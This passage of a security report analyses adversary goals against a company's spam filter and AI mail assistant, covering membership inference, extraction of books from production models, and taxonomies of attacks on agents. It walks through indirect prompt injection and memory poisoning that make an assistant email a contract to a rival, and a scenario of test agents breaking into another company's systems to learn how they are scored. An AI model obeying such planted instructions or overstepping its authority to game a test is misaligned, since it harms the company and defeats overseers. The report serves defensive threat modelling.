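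An example illustrates the second problem. Suppose an adversary has 2,000 messages, and 1,000 of them were in the filter's training data. A "narrow" attack identifies 10 of the training messages with certainty and guesses at random on the other 1,990. A "broad" attack has the same slight advantage over guessing on every message but is never certain about any.

| | Narrow attack | Broad attack |
|---|---|---|
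| Expected correct guesses | 1,005 of 2,000 | 1,005 of 2,000 |
| Average accuracy | 50.25% | 50.25% |
| Training messages among its 10 surest guesses | 10 | About 5 |
| True-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% | About 1% | About 0.1% |

Here, the true-positive rate is the share of training messages that the attack correctly identifies, and the false-positive rate is the share of other messages that it wrongly identifies as training messages. An audit that reported only accuracy would give the same reassuring result for both attacks, even though the broad one is practically useless and the narrow one completely exposes ten people.

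Carlini and colleagues found the opposite problem in a real attack. They trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures and kept another 25,000 for comparison. A simple method, which treats pictures with a low error as training pictures, was 60% accurate. But among the 1% of pictures with the lowest error, only 48% were training pictures. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the method identified no training pictures. Most of its accuracy came from recognising pictures that were not in the training data.

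They recommended reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. This has since become standard, and *LeakBoost* (2026) calls it the convention in recent work. The older summary measure, AUC, is the probability that an attack gives a random training record a higher score than a random record outside the training set. An attack with an AUC of 0.5 does no better than chance. Like accuracy, AUC reflects parts of an attack's performance that have little to do with confident guesses.

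Even when an attack has a low false-positive rate, how much an adversary can learn depends on how many of the tested messages were in the training data. Suppose an attack has a true-positive rate of 1% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If half of the messages the adversary tests were in the training data, a positive result would be right 91% of the time. If only one in a hundred were, it would be right 9% of the time. An adversary who already suspects one employee can therefore be much more confident in a positive result than one who searches everybody's mail.

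#### A stronger attack and its results on language models

Some records are easy for a model whether or not it trained on them. A short, conventional email may have a low error simply because it resembles thousands of others. The attack that Carlini and colleagues developed, called LiRA, takes this into account by comparing models that trained on the record with models that did not. Let ℓ be the error of the model under attack on the record. The attack calculates

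Λ = p(ℓ | the model trained on the record) / p(ℓ | it did not)

and treats a high value as evidence of membership. To estimate the two probabilities, the adversary trains many reference models on similar data. LiRA identified ten times as many training records as earlier attacks did at low false-positive rates.

Because training even one large language model is expensive, researchers for several years tested these models mostly with weaker attacks, which did little better than chance. It was unclear whether the models were safe or the attacks were poor. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by training more than 4,000 reference models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters.

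When the models saw each training example once, as is common in large training runs, LiRA beat chance only modestly, with an AUC below 0.7. The AUC was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest model, though it did not fall steadily with size. Repeating the data increased the risk, raising the AUC for a model with 140 million parameters from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

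Hayes and colleagues mainly report AUC, but they also examined the 1,000 examples that LiRA ranked as most likely to have been in one model's training data. Of these, 713 had been, compared with about 500 expected by chance, so even the attack's strongest predictions were wrong about 29% of the time. That might be enough to make somebody suspicious of an employee, but not to prove anything.

Longer examples and those the model saw late in training tended to be more vulnerable. For many others, the attack was close to random guessing, and its result could change if the researchers retrained the model with the data in a different order. A company that tests a single version of its model may get a result that doesn't hold for the next version.

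These results estimate what a very capable adversary could do, since the researchers knew how the models had been trained and could see their exact error on each example. An outsider who learns only whether the company's filter delivered a message has much less information. But a mail filter is small enough that training 128 reference copies, the number used in most of these experiments, might cost very little, and the outsider's main difficulty would be finding similar data.

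#### Extraction varies from book to book

A record vulnerable to membership inference may be safe from extraction. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 examples that LiRA had correctly identified. For the most exposed of them, an adversary would have needed more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A test for one kind of attack therefore can't replace a test for the other.

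The clearest evidence of extraction comes from books. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models whose parameters are public on 200 books. They divided each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, gave the model the first half of a passage and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the second half:

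p = Pr(token 51 | tokens 1–50) × Pr(token 52 | tokens 1–51) × … × Pr(token 100 | tokens 1–99)

If p is the probability that one attempt produces the passage, an adversary needs 1/p attempts on average to obtain it. Even if a model gave each correct token a probability of 90%, p would be about 0.5%, or one success in 200 attempts. A high p is therefore strong evidence that the model has memorised the passage. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extractable if p was at least 0.1%.

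Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost entirely, including *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* novel. Earlier research usually reported an average over random passages, which would hide such cases. If a model could reproduce one book out of 200 and nothing from the others, the average would be 0.5%, but the author of that book would be completely unprotected.

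Commercial assistants have safeguards meant to prevent this, but Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, obtained long passages from four of them. In tests from August and September 2025, they recovered 95.8% of the same *Harry Potter* novel nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They used different settings for each model, so the figures don't rank the models by risk. Most of their experiments across eleven books in copyright recovered 10% or less.

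The company shouldn't apply these figures to an employee's email, because copies and quotations of a famous novel may appear many times in a model's training data, while an email may appear only once. Researchers don't fully understand why models memorise some texts and not others, so the company should test the kinds of record it wants to protect.

### Tests and controls for goal D

The company can test its filter with canaries, which are artificial records made for testing. Testers could write 2,000 realistic messages, add a random half to the training data and see how many of the added messages they can identify afterwards. With 100 messages left out of training, a single wrong guess gives a false-positive rate of 1%, so measuring performance at a rate of 0.1% takes at least 1,000 left-out messages, and preferably several times as many. The canaries should include long and unusual messages,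 because an average over ordinary ones could miss the employees who are most exposed. The filter also learns from the canaries, so it is better to run the test on a copy.

Among methods that limit exposure, Carlini and colleagues describe differential privacy as the most widely deployed for neural networks. It restricts how much any one record can affect the trained model. In its simplest form, adding or removing a record can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is a number the developer chooses. It follows that

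true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate

for every possible membership attack. With ε = 1, an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can identify at most 0.27% of training records. With ε = 8, the factor is nearly 3,000 and the formula gives no protection at that false-positive rate, although real attacks may do much worse than the formula allows. A supplier who says only that its product "uses differential privacy" has left out the number that matters. Smaller values of ε also tend to make the model less accurate.

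The guarantee applies to one record at a time. If three colleagues report copies of the same message, the protection for that message weakens from ε = 1 to ε = 3, and the limit on the true-positive rate rises from 0.27% to about 2%. The company should therefore remove duplicates before training. It can also reduce the number of passes through the data and keep the filter's scores from outsiders. Neither of these two measures has a proven guarantee, and Carlini and colleagues note that stronger attacks have defeated many such defences.

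For a few especially sensitive messages, a simpler control is to let employees report them without adding them to the training data. The filter may then make more mistakes on similar mail. But an adversary who tests for one of those messages can learn only that the filter did not train on it, and can no longer infer from this whether the employee reported it.

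## Classifying goals against language models and agents

The company's mail filter can only block or deliver a message, so an adversary who attacks it wants a wrong label, a slower service or information about its training data. The assistant can also write replies and send files, so an adversary who gains influence over it can make it take actions, such as emailing a contract to a stranger, even if the covering note contains no errors.

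An agent is software that repeatedly prompts a language model, uses the output to choose an action such as a search or an email, and includes the result in the next prompt. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) traces many attacks on agents to confusion about authority. An agent should give most weight to its developer, then to the operator, then to the user, and least to text it comes across while working. In practice, most agents highly trust that text, which is why a company's assistant may follow instructions in a stranger's email.

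One attack on an agent can also involve several goals in sequence. To obtain the contract, the adversary first has to violate integrity by making the assistant follow the wrong instructions. The assistant then uses its access to the company's files, and the company loses confidentiality, which is the adversary's final goal.

### Prompt injection under four goals

NIST's index lists prompt injection (NISTAML.018) under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse. It lists indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015), in which a third party plants instructions in something the model reads, under only the first three. This is probably because people who want to misuse a model are usually its users and can type to it directly. Vassilev and colleagues note that the user is often the victim of an indirect injection.

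The table applies their examples to the company's assistant.

| Goal | Who gives the instructions | What they tell the assistant to do |
|---|---|---|
| Availability breakdown | An outside sender | Carry out a long, pointless task before each answer, or stop using its search function |
| Integrity violation | An outside sender | Summarise an offer wrongly, or send similar malicious messages to everyone in the address book |
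| Privacy compromise | An outside sender | Forward certain mail to an outside inbox |
| Misuse enablement | An employee | Write something that the company has set it to refuse |

An investigator who finds hidden instructions in a message has identified the technique but still has to read the instructions to learn the goal. Even then the goal may be unclear, because the message may only direct the model to a web page that contains further instructions.

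Some attacks also fit more than one row. Vassilev and colleagues describe a "blend" of integrity and privacy attacks, in which the model gathers information about its user and then leaks it. An availability attack may also serve another goal. For example, if a fraudster disables the assistant's search function on the day a false invoice arrives, staff may be unable to look up the supplier's real phone number, which brings the fraudster closer to goal C (one fraudulent message reaches the finance director, who pays).

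### Enablers and outcomes

Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, handles such sequences by dividing goals into enablers, which give the adversary more leverage, and outcomes, which do the damage.

| Code | Goal | Role | Example with the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Data exfiltration or privacy leakage | Outcome | It sends a contract to an outsider |
| G2 | Integrity subversion or safety bypass | Either | It follows a stranger's instructions |
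| G3 | Privilege escalation or unauthorised access | Enabler | It opens files that the stranger could not open |
| G4 | Resource abuse or denial of service | Outcome | It runs up a large bill |
| G5 | Fraud or financial harm | Outcome | It starts a payment that nobody approved |
| G6 | Persistence or backdoor | Enabler | It stores a false instruction and obeys it for weeks |
| G7 | Supply-chain compromise | Enabler | It loads a plug-in that an adversary has altered |

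This division helps a risk assessor avoid double counting. If a register has separate loss estimates for unauthorised access to files and for leaked contracts, the assessor may count the same stolen contract twice. The assessor can instead estimate the loss only for the outcome and use the enablers to judge how likely the adversary is to achieve it. Enablers still deserve separate attention, since the same access to a company's files could lead to either a leak or fraud.

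The division also clarifies the supply-chain entry that NIST's index lists beside its goals. Dehghantanha calls supply-chain compromise a goal too, but treats it as a means to another goal.

However, a goal's role depends on the adversary. MITRE's case study describes a group that sold access to other people's AI accounts. The group had what it needed as soon as it got in, so unauthorised access was close to an outcome for it. An assessor should decide each goal's role for each adversary instead of copying it from the table.

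Drawing several attacks as chains can show where they overlap. MITRE did this for incidents involving OpenClaw, an agent that can complete tasks without continuous human oversight. The team looked for "chokepoint techniques" that adversaries rely on (Sundar, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*). A control at a chokepoint can prevent several outcomes.

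### Fields for entry, duration and damage

Chu uses four fields to describe an adversary: position, knowledge, goal and persistence. The adversary may be external, semi-trusted (such as a malicious user) or in the supply chain, and its knowledge ranges from black-box to white-box. Its goal is to violate confidentiality, integrity or availability. Persistence distinguishes a single interaction from a sustained campaign.

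The goal field does a poor job of distinguishing attacks on agents. Chu finds that integrity is the dominant property at every layer of an agent system, from the model to the organisation's oversight, because the harm consists of actions contrary to the user's intent. Nearly every entry in a register for the assistant could therefore have the label "integrity".

Persistence is more informative, and Chu uses it to classify attacks by the delay between planting the attack and its effect. The effect may come during the same call to the model, later in the same session, or in a later session through the agent's stored memory. Another class covers attacks that are not limited to particular sessions, including backdoors in the model itself and "drift", in which harmful behaviour builds up through exposure to a biased environment without any single malicious input.

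A company can use these delays to decide how long to keep its records. In an attack through memory, planting the instruction looks like an ordinary write to memory and triggering it looks like an ordinary read, so no single session contains evidence of both. If the company deleted the assistant's logs every night, it could not connect a bad reply in June with a message from May. Chu found no benchmark that covers backdoors, drift or attacks across sessions, so standard tests offer little reassurance here.

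Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, divide the violated property more finely. They split integrity into four:

- Goal integrity: the agent pursues the objective that someone authorised.
- State and knowledge integrity: nobody has tampered with its memory or the information it retrieves.
- Action and authorisation integrity: its actions stay within the authority it has received.
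- Interaction and trust integrity: it treats information according to where the information came from.

They keep confidentiality and availability, and add oversight and accountability, as well as physical safety for robots and similar systems. For each family of threats, they also record the affected part of the system (the "surface"), the boundary the attack crosses (such as the one between an agent and its tools), and the arrangements of agents on which researchers have tested the attack.

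Two studies of attacks between agents show why the property needs its own field. In one, adversaries tampered with the agents' messages, and agents arranged in a chain were particularly vulnerable. In the other, the researchers measured leaks of invented personal information, and chains were generally among the arrangements that leaked less. The studies tested different properties and gave the attacker different powers, so their results don't conflict. A company asking whether a chain of agents is safe therefore has to say which property it wants to protect.

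Baek and colleagues deliberately leave out the order of events, which is a drawback for a threat model. If a set of labels includes both "authorisation" and "confidentiality", the assessor can't tell from the labels which violation led to the other and has to write out the chain of events separately.

### Sorting attacks by cause

Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, give each attack exactly one main class, according to the mechanism that makes it work. There are eight classes:

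- prompt injection and hijacked actions
- attacks on tools and their descriptions
- poisoning of memory or retrieved documents
- attacks that spread between agents
- backdoors
- attacks on agents that write code or operate a computer
- malicious add-ons and other supply-chain attacks
- manipulation of goals and plans

They record the attacker's objective and the resulting impact in separate fields. A dispute between their two coders shows how the main class is chosen. A source described a backdoor that takes effect when an agent uses a tool. One coder classified it as an attack on tools, because the harm appears there, and the other as a backdoor. The final decision was "backdoor", because the planted trigger, not the tool, causes the behaviour.

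Separating an attack's objective from its impact accounts for consequences the adversary never sought, a problem that MITRE's Impact tactic leaves open. However, Truong-Le and colleagues don't count two attacks as different if only their objectives differ, so a message that makes an assistant leak a contract could share a record with a similar message that makes it delete one. A shared record suits an engineer choosing a control, because the same control may stop both attacks, but a company estimating losses needs separate records.

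Their data can also help an engineer check whether anybody has tested a proposed safeguard. They found 660 links between an attack and a safeguard against it. Researchers had tested the safeguard in 278 of these cases, and the protection was strong in only 32. Of the 452 safeguards, 247 were meant to prevent attacks and only 2 dealt with recovery.

Labels for types of attack can be too broad for choosing controls. Chu describes two real incidents that both fall under "Insecure Plugin Design" in a list from OWASP, an organisation that publishes guidance on software security. In one, a mail tool for agents leaked messages by blind copy. In the other, a project file led the programming assistant GitHub Copilot to run an attacker's code. Checking a tool's origin before installing it addresses the first, while isolating what the agent reads and runs addresses the second. OWASP's list also doesn't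 identify the adversary's goal, and Dehghantanha matches its 2025 categories to routes of attack.

### How far to trust the categories

All four taxonomies come from reviews of published work, but the researchers checked their classifications to very different degrees.

| Taxonomy | Basis | Check on the classification |
|---|---|---|
| Dehghantanha | About 100 candidate sources, of which about 40 went to full review | Two researchers screened titles and abstracts independently; the account of the method gives no agreement figure |
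| Chu | 116 papers | One author classified them all, with no test of reliability |
| Baek and colleagues | 66 studies, grouped into 32 families of threats | The account of the method gives no agreement figure |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | 98 sources describing 284 attacks | Two coders worked independently and agreed on the main class for 78.62% of 159 attacks |

Two people can agree by luck, so Truong-Le and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa:

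κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of attacks on which the coders agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The coders' kappa of 0.75 implies that they would have agreed on about 14% of the attacks by chance alone.

That result covers only attacks that both coders listed and classified. Between them the coders listed 367 different attacks, but only 164 appeared on both lists. They agreed fairly well about which class an attack belonged to but much less about what counted as one attack. The paper's table of agreement also has no row for the attacker's objective or the impact, the two fields that matter most when classifying goals.

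A company can run the same check on its own register. Two reviewers could independently classify 30 entries and compare their answers. If they often disagree about the goal, the descriptions of the desired results are probably too vague.

None of the four taxonomies shows which attacks are common in practice. Truong-Le and colleagues warn that their counts reflect what researchers have written about, and one paper can contribute several attacks.

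### One document sent to an outsider

Suppose a rival wants to see the prices in a supplier's contract. In the template used for goals A to D, this becomes:

- Goal E: Within a month, the adversary wants the company's assistant to send one named contract to an outside address, so that the supplier's prices reach a rival.

The goal is specific, because no other document will do. The chain could run as follows, with Dehghantanha's codes where they fit.

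| Step | What happens | Role | A control at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The filter delivers the rival's message | Enabler (evasion of the filter) | Better filtering |
| 2 | The assistant treats text in the message as instructions | Enabler (G2) | Marking outside text as untrusted |
| 3 | The assistant opens the contract, which the rival could not do | Enabler (G3) | Giving the assistant access only to the files that the current task needs |
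| 4 | The assistant emails the contract to the rival | Outcome (G1) | Asking an employee to approve files sent to new addresses |
| 5 | The rival undercuts the supplier | Later consequence | None in the mail system |

Each of the assistant's actions may look normal in the logs, because opening contracts and sending attachments are part of its job. Baek and colleagues point out that individually permitted operations can combine into something nobody authorised. A reviewer who checks permissions one at a time would therefore find nothing wrong.

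Dehghantanha proposes a measure of how much stands between an outsider and a harmful action, called privilege-escalation distance. The reviewer draws the system as a graph, with an arrow wherever one part can influence another, and finds the shortest path from any untrusted input to any privileged action:

PED = min dist(u, π)

where u ranges over the untrusted inputs and π over the privileged actions. For the assistant, the path might run from the delivered message to the model's prompt and then to the "send" command, a distance of 2. If an employee has to approve each outgoing file, the distance rises to 3.

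The measure reveals shortcuts that a designer has overlooked, but its basic form gives every step the same weight. A thorough review by an employee and a pop-up that everybody clicks through would each add 1.

### A flood of useless replies

A general goal against the assistant resembles goal A (staff stop using the filter):

- Goal F: Within a week, the adversary wants the company's assistant to give useless replies to at least half of the messages it answers, whichever they are, so that the company's staff stop using it.

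Suppose the assistant normally answers 2,000 messages a day, and the adversary sends messages that each draw one useless reply. For useless replies to make up half of all replies, 2,000 of the adversary's messages would have to get past the filter every day. The filter usually misses 5% of such messages, so the adversary would have to send about 40,000 a day, and somebody would surely notice.

Now suppose the assistant keeps notes that it reads before each reply, and a single message that gets past the filter can plant a false instruction in them. The adversary would need about 20 attempts on average to get a message through, and the instruction could then spoil all 2,000 replies. Because the instruction persists, the adversary needs far fewer attempts to achieve the general goal. The chain consists of a message that the assistant obeys (G2), a stored instruction (G6) and then the useless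 replies.

The final step is hard to code. G4 includes denial of service, but Dehghantanha's examples concern wasted computing, exhausted quotas and large bills, and a useless reply may cost no more than a good one. G2 covers incorrect outputs, so it fits the replies better, but it says nothing about staff losing a service they relied on. Applying each scheme's definitions to both goals, with the planted note as the route for goal F, gives this:

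| Scheme | Goal E: one contract | Goal F: useless replies |
|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues | Privacy compromise | Availability breakdown |
| Dehghantanha | G2, then G3, then G1 | G2, then G6, then G2 or G4 |
| Chu | External, black-box, confidentiality, one-shot | External, black-box, availability, persistent |
| Baek and colleagues | Reasoning and tools; trust integrity, authorisation integrity and confidentiality | Memory; knowledge integrity and availability |
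| Truong-Le and colleagues | Prompt injection, with theft of a document as the objective | Memory poisoning, with disruption as the objective |

If the adversary pursued goal F with thousands of separate messages instead, Truong-Le and colleagues would classify the attack as prompt injection, like goal E. They assign the main class by the attack's route, so the same goal can appear in two classes and different goals can appear in the same class. They also require a security-relevant effect beyond undesirable text. An assistant that emails useless replies to customers probably meets that requirement, but one that only drafts them for staff to read might not.

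No scheme in the table has a field for specificity. Each gives the same label to stealing one contract and stealing the whole mailbox, although the second might be easier to notice and far more damaging. The register therefore has to keep the written goal alongside any code.

### Harm with no outside adversary

Suppose a developer is testing a group of AI agents, and some of them break into another company's systems to find out how the test is scored. No outsider told them to do it, and nobody planted instructions in anything they read.

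The company whose systems the agents break into can record the attack in an ordinary threat model as unauthorised access by an external party. The developer's own threat model is harder to complete because the objective behind the break-in came from how the agents approached the test, so there is no adversary to name in a form that begins with "the adversary wants".

The schemes differ in how well they handle this case. Vassilev and colleagues cover only failures that an adversary causes. Dehghantanha's G3 describes the break-in well, but the paper's five kinds of adversary (outsiders, content providers, supply-chain attackers, insiders and compromised services) don't include an agent acting on its own objective. Truong-Le and colleagues leave out ordinary model errors and record how an attacker gained access and where they inserted something malicious, fields that would be empty here.

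Chu's drift class allows for harm without a malicious input, but it describes behaviour that shifts gradually over many sessions. The agents in this example break in during a single test, so calling this "drift" would wrongly suggest a gradual change.

Baek and colleagues come closest. A reviewer could record violations of authorisation integrity and oversight without naming an adversary, and their families of threats include escape from isolation and "specification gaming", in which an agent meets the stated measure of success while defeating its purpose. Trying to learn how a test is scored is related to specification gaming but not the same. However, they include deceptive or misaligned behaviour only if an adversary induced it, somebody planted it or an attacker could exploit it, because they don't want to treat every alignment failure as an attack.

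Microsoft's category of unintentional failures does not require an adversary, so it can include such a case. But "unintentional" describes the developer's position better than it describes the behaviour of agents that broke into another company's systems, and the word may lead an investigator to expect a simple malfunction.

A register can handle such cases if it records the harmful result separately from the source of the objective. The options for the source could be "outsider", "user", "supplier", "the system itself" and "unknown". The result, the violated property and the chain of steps would be recorded in the same form for every source.

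The same problem could arise at the invented company without an attack. Suppose a manager tells the assistant to clear a backlog of unanswered mail, and it sends the confidential contract to a customer who innocently asked about prices. The harm could be close to that of goal E. Better filtering or a search for hidden instructions would not have helped, because the customer's message was legitimate. Requiring an employee to approve files sent to new addresses could have stopped both the rival's attack and this mistake.

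## Judging which goals are likely to be pursued

A taxonomy lists goals an adversary could have, and an assessor still has to judge which ones anybody is likely to pursue. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), for example, lists 19 attacker objectives and leaves each organisation to decide which pose the greatest risk to its own systems. An assessor can approach this by asking four questions about each goal:

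1. Who would gain if the attack succeeded?
2. How much would success be worth to them?
3. What access do they have?
4. Could they get the same thing more cheaply?

The answers fit into a simple formula. If a route has a probability p of success, success is worth V to the adversary and the attempt costs c, the expected gain is

pV − c

The expected gain from an attack depends partly on the adversary's time and the risk of punishment. An attack is unlikely if the expected gain is negative or if another route offers a larger one. The assessor can only guess at these numbers, and some people attack out of spite, which is hard to quantify. Rough guesses are still useful because the differences between goals are often large.

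### The mail system's four goals

A spammer who sends only a small share of a company's malicious mail probably has little reason to pursue goal A (staff stop using the filter). Suppose the spammer sends 10 of the 1,000 malicious messages that arrive each day. Turning off the filter would let through 950 more a day, but only about 10 would be the spammer's. Rewording those 10 messages is easier, and the spammer doesn't share the benefit with competitors. Goal A could be more attractive if thousands of companies use the same filter and it learns from all of them.

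An employee who resents the filter is a more plausible adversary, because staff choose the labels for its training data. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 139 practitioners, one respondent described workers at a partner organisation who labelled training data, felt threatened by automation, and stalled or sabotaged the work.

Goal B (the filter blocks a supplier's bid) is worth more to a rival when fewer suppliers are bidding. Suppose four suppliers are equally likely to win a contract that would bring a profit of $200,000. Removing one bid raises each remaining bidder's chance from a quarter to a third, which is worth about $16,700. If there are only two bidders, removing one raises the other's chance from a half to certainty, which is worth $100,000. The rival can send mail to the company, but needs staff to report it and has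 to guess the bid's wording. Bribing someone to lose the bid might be more reliable. Goal B is therefore unlikely for most contracts, but deserves attention when a large contract has only two bidders.

Goal C (a fraudulent message reaches the finance director) is the most likely of the four. If the director would pay one in 50 false invoices for $50,000, each invoice that gets past the filter is worth an average of $1,000 to the fraudster. With 20 versions, the fraudster has at most a 64% chance of getting one through, so could expect up to $640. Language models can write the versions in minutes, and the fraudster can send them to hundreds of companies, so the cost per company may be a few dollars. The fraudster could also seek the same payment by phoning the director or taking over a supplier's mailbox, which reduces the need to evade the filter without making the fraud less likely.

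Few people would obviously benefit from Goal D (finding out whether one employee's message was in the training data). A fraudster might want to know whether the employee reported a message, but an outsider sees little of the filter's output and could learn more by phoning the employee. A manager trying to identify whoever reported a message has a stronger motive, but could probably get the list of reports from the IT department. An attack on the model is likely only if the adversary has a strong interest in one person and no access to the reports.

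### The dispute over realistic threat models

Several researchers have argued that much of the literature on attacks skips these questions. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, examined papers on defending classifiers against small changes to their inputs. Well over fifty of these papers used much the same rules. The attacker receives a random example x with the correct label y and looks for the change δ that does the most damage:

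maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ < ε

Here ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change and ε is the largest size allowed. In images, the limit is meant to keep the change hard to see. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need the changed input to be indistinguishable from the original, but found no compelling example.

A popular example was a stop sign subtly altered to fool self-driving cars. An attacker who wants a car to miss the sign can knock it over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. People who illegally stream boxing matches do have to get past automated copyright checks, but their viewers will tolerate obvious cropping. Email spammers write their messages from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to. The fraudster in goal C also has no original and only has to keep the bank account number and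 a believable request.

An attacker may only have to submit unaltered inputs and wait for the model to make a mistake, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. The company's filter already misses 5% of malicious messages. A defence that blocks altered messages but misses more unaltered ones could therefore help this kind of attacker.

They also reproduce a comparison showing that one hardened model was worth using only if attackers of the assumed kind were present at least 7.1% of the time. The reasoning behind such a threshold is simple. If a defence adds a percentage points of error without an attacker and removes b points under attack, it breaks even when attackers are present in a share of cases equal to

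a / (a + b)

For example, a defence that adds 1 point of everyday error and removes 13 points of error under attack has a threshold of 1/14, or 7.1%. At the invented company, malicious messages make up only 1% of mail, and few of them would be tailored to the filter. But the formula weights all errors equally. If each error under attack did 100 times as much harm as an everyday one, the threshold would fall to about 0.08%. Anyone who uses this argument to reject a defence has to state how much harm each kind of error does.

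#### Evidence about attackers' methods

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that actual attackers use simple tactics. A gradient shows how to change an input to increase the model's error fastest, and calculating it requires the parameters of the model or of a substitute. According to the slides for their paper, they searched the AI Incident Database and found no incident that involved gradients or "adversarial examples" (inputs designed to fool a model).

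Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a security company's phishing website detector. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 phishing samples, which needed expert review. Most were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the others, the researchers found techniques that attackers had known for decades.

This is good evidence that simple methods work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones. A well-optimised page could make the detector misclassify it with high confidence, so it would not be among the uncertain samples. An incident report is also unlikely to describe how the attacker designed the input. The slides' answer to whether real attackers compute gradients is "We cannot prove it (yet)".

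Apruzzese and colleagues' criticism of how researchers measure an attack's cost, usually by counting queries, is easier to support. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and was the last to submit, while the third-place team needed 608 and was the first. Both relied only on their expertise. An attacker paying for skilled labour might prefer the third-place team's method despite the extra queries. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that Apruzzese and colleagues found at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none included human effort.

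#### Evidence about access

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 practitioners from April to July 2023 about what outsiders could access in their AI systems.

| Attack | What outsiders must be able to reach | Share of practitioners reporting this |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor through training data | Training data and the deployed model's inputs | 4.7% |
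| White-box evasion | The model and its inputs | 4.1% |
| Black-box evasion | Inputs, but not the model | 34.6% |
| Membership inference | Inputs and outputs | 37.3% |

All the attacks examined in the practitioner survey were possible in some systems, but research often assumed that attackers had too much access. In 13 of 16 poisoning papers in an earlier review, the attacker altered 10–30% of the training data. Most of the papers on black-box evasion needed 100 to 1,000 queries. Only 4.8% of practitioners reported a limit in that range, but the attacks would also fit within the limits of another 24% who allowed more queries, including 15.6% who set no limit.

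The low figure for training data may also understate outsiders' access. Many practitioners who said outsiders couldn't reach their training data took some of it from public sources, where an outsider could have tampered with it earlier. The invented company might also say that outsiders can't reach its training data, even though they write most of the mail that its staff report. About half the practitioners also adapted models made by someone else, which could already contain a backdoor.

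The survey measured opportunity, so it can help answer the question about access but not the one about motive. Grosse and colleagues also didn't send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. The survey's percentages therefore provide little evidence about systems like the company's assistant.

#### The case for worst-case analysis

The usual reply to these critics is that a worst-case analysis is meant to establish the most any adversary could do, including one who appears after the defence is in use, rather than to forecast what adversaries will do. A defence that stops an attacker with full knowledge will also stop a less informed attacker who has the same options. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that defences have to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. It reports successful attacks on seven of nine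 defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Several had appeared strong because they obstructed the standard attack, but a determined attacker could have found another.

Gradient-based tests can also stand in for attackers who don't use gradients. Such an attacker could make random changes to a malicious file and keep whichever works best. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes that this search is much like a gradient-based one, but with less guidance. This is plausible, but success against a laboratory model may not carry over to a deployed one. According to *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, papers have reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but the attacks work less well against commercial cloud services.

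Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the 2018 critique, partly disagreed with his colleagues in the paper itself. He argued that a model's ordinary error rate isn't enough to judge its security, which also depends on whether attackers can easily find errors, repeat them and reuse them against other models. He thought it was usually too optimistic to assume an attacker is never present and too pessimistic to assume one always is.

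A worst-case result holds only for the changes its rules allow. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best available defence for a set of handwritten digits. Nobody had broken this defence under the usual limit on small changes, but it failed every time when they changed only the background and left the digits readable. Drawing a random line across the image also defeated the defence, with a median of six queries.

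Worst-case analysis is the right way to judge a supplier's claim that its filter is secure against reworded messages. It also suits decisions where one successful attack would do irreversible harm. For example, the company should require approval before its assistant sends contracts to strangers, even if nobody has tried to steal one yet. But when spending a limited budget, the company should give more weight to likely attackers. Phoning suppliers before paying into new accounts would probably prevent more fraud than hardening the filter against attacks that require access to its parameters.

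### What has changed since these studies

The main claim about gradients still stands, but recent papers add little independent evidence for it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, cites Apruzzese and colleagues and repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to avoid detection. In *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), two editors and 23 other experts still report relatively few documented incidents. Relying partly on the same earlier work, they say that attackers prefer phishing, stolen passwords and compromised suppliers to attacks optimised against a model. They nevertheless recommend preparing for sophisticated attacks because the harm could be great.

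This debate gives little reassurance about AI agents, because someone who plants instructions in an email needs neither gradients nor the model's parameters. Prompt injection may itself be the easy route. Pustozerova and colleagues list several officially catalogued flaws in AI agents, including EchoLeak, which affected an agent's data. A catalogue entry proves that a weakness exists, but an assessor needs other evidence to conclude that attackers have used it.

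### What ATLAS's maturity labels show

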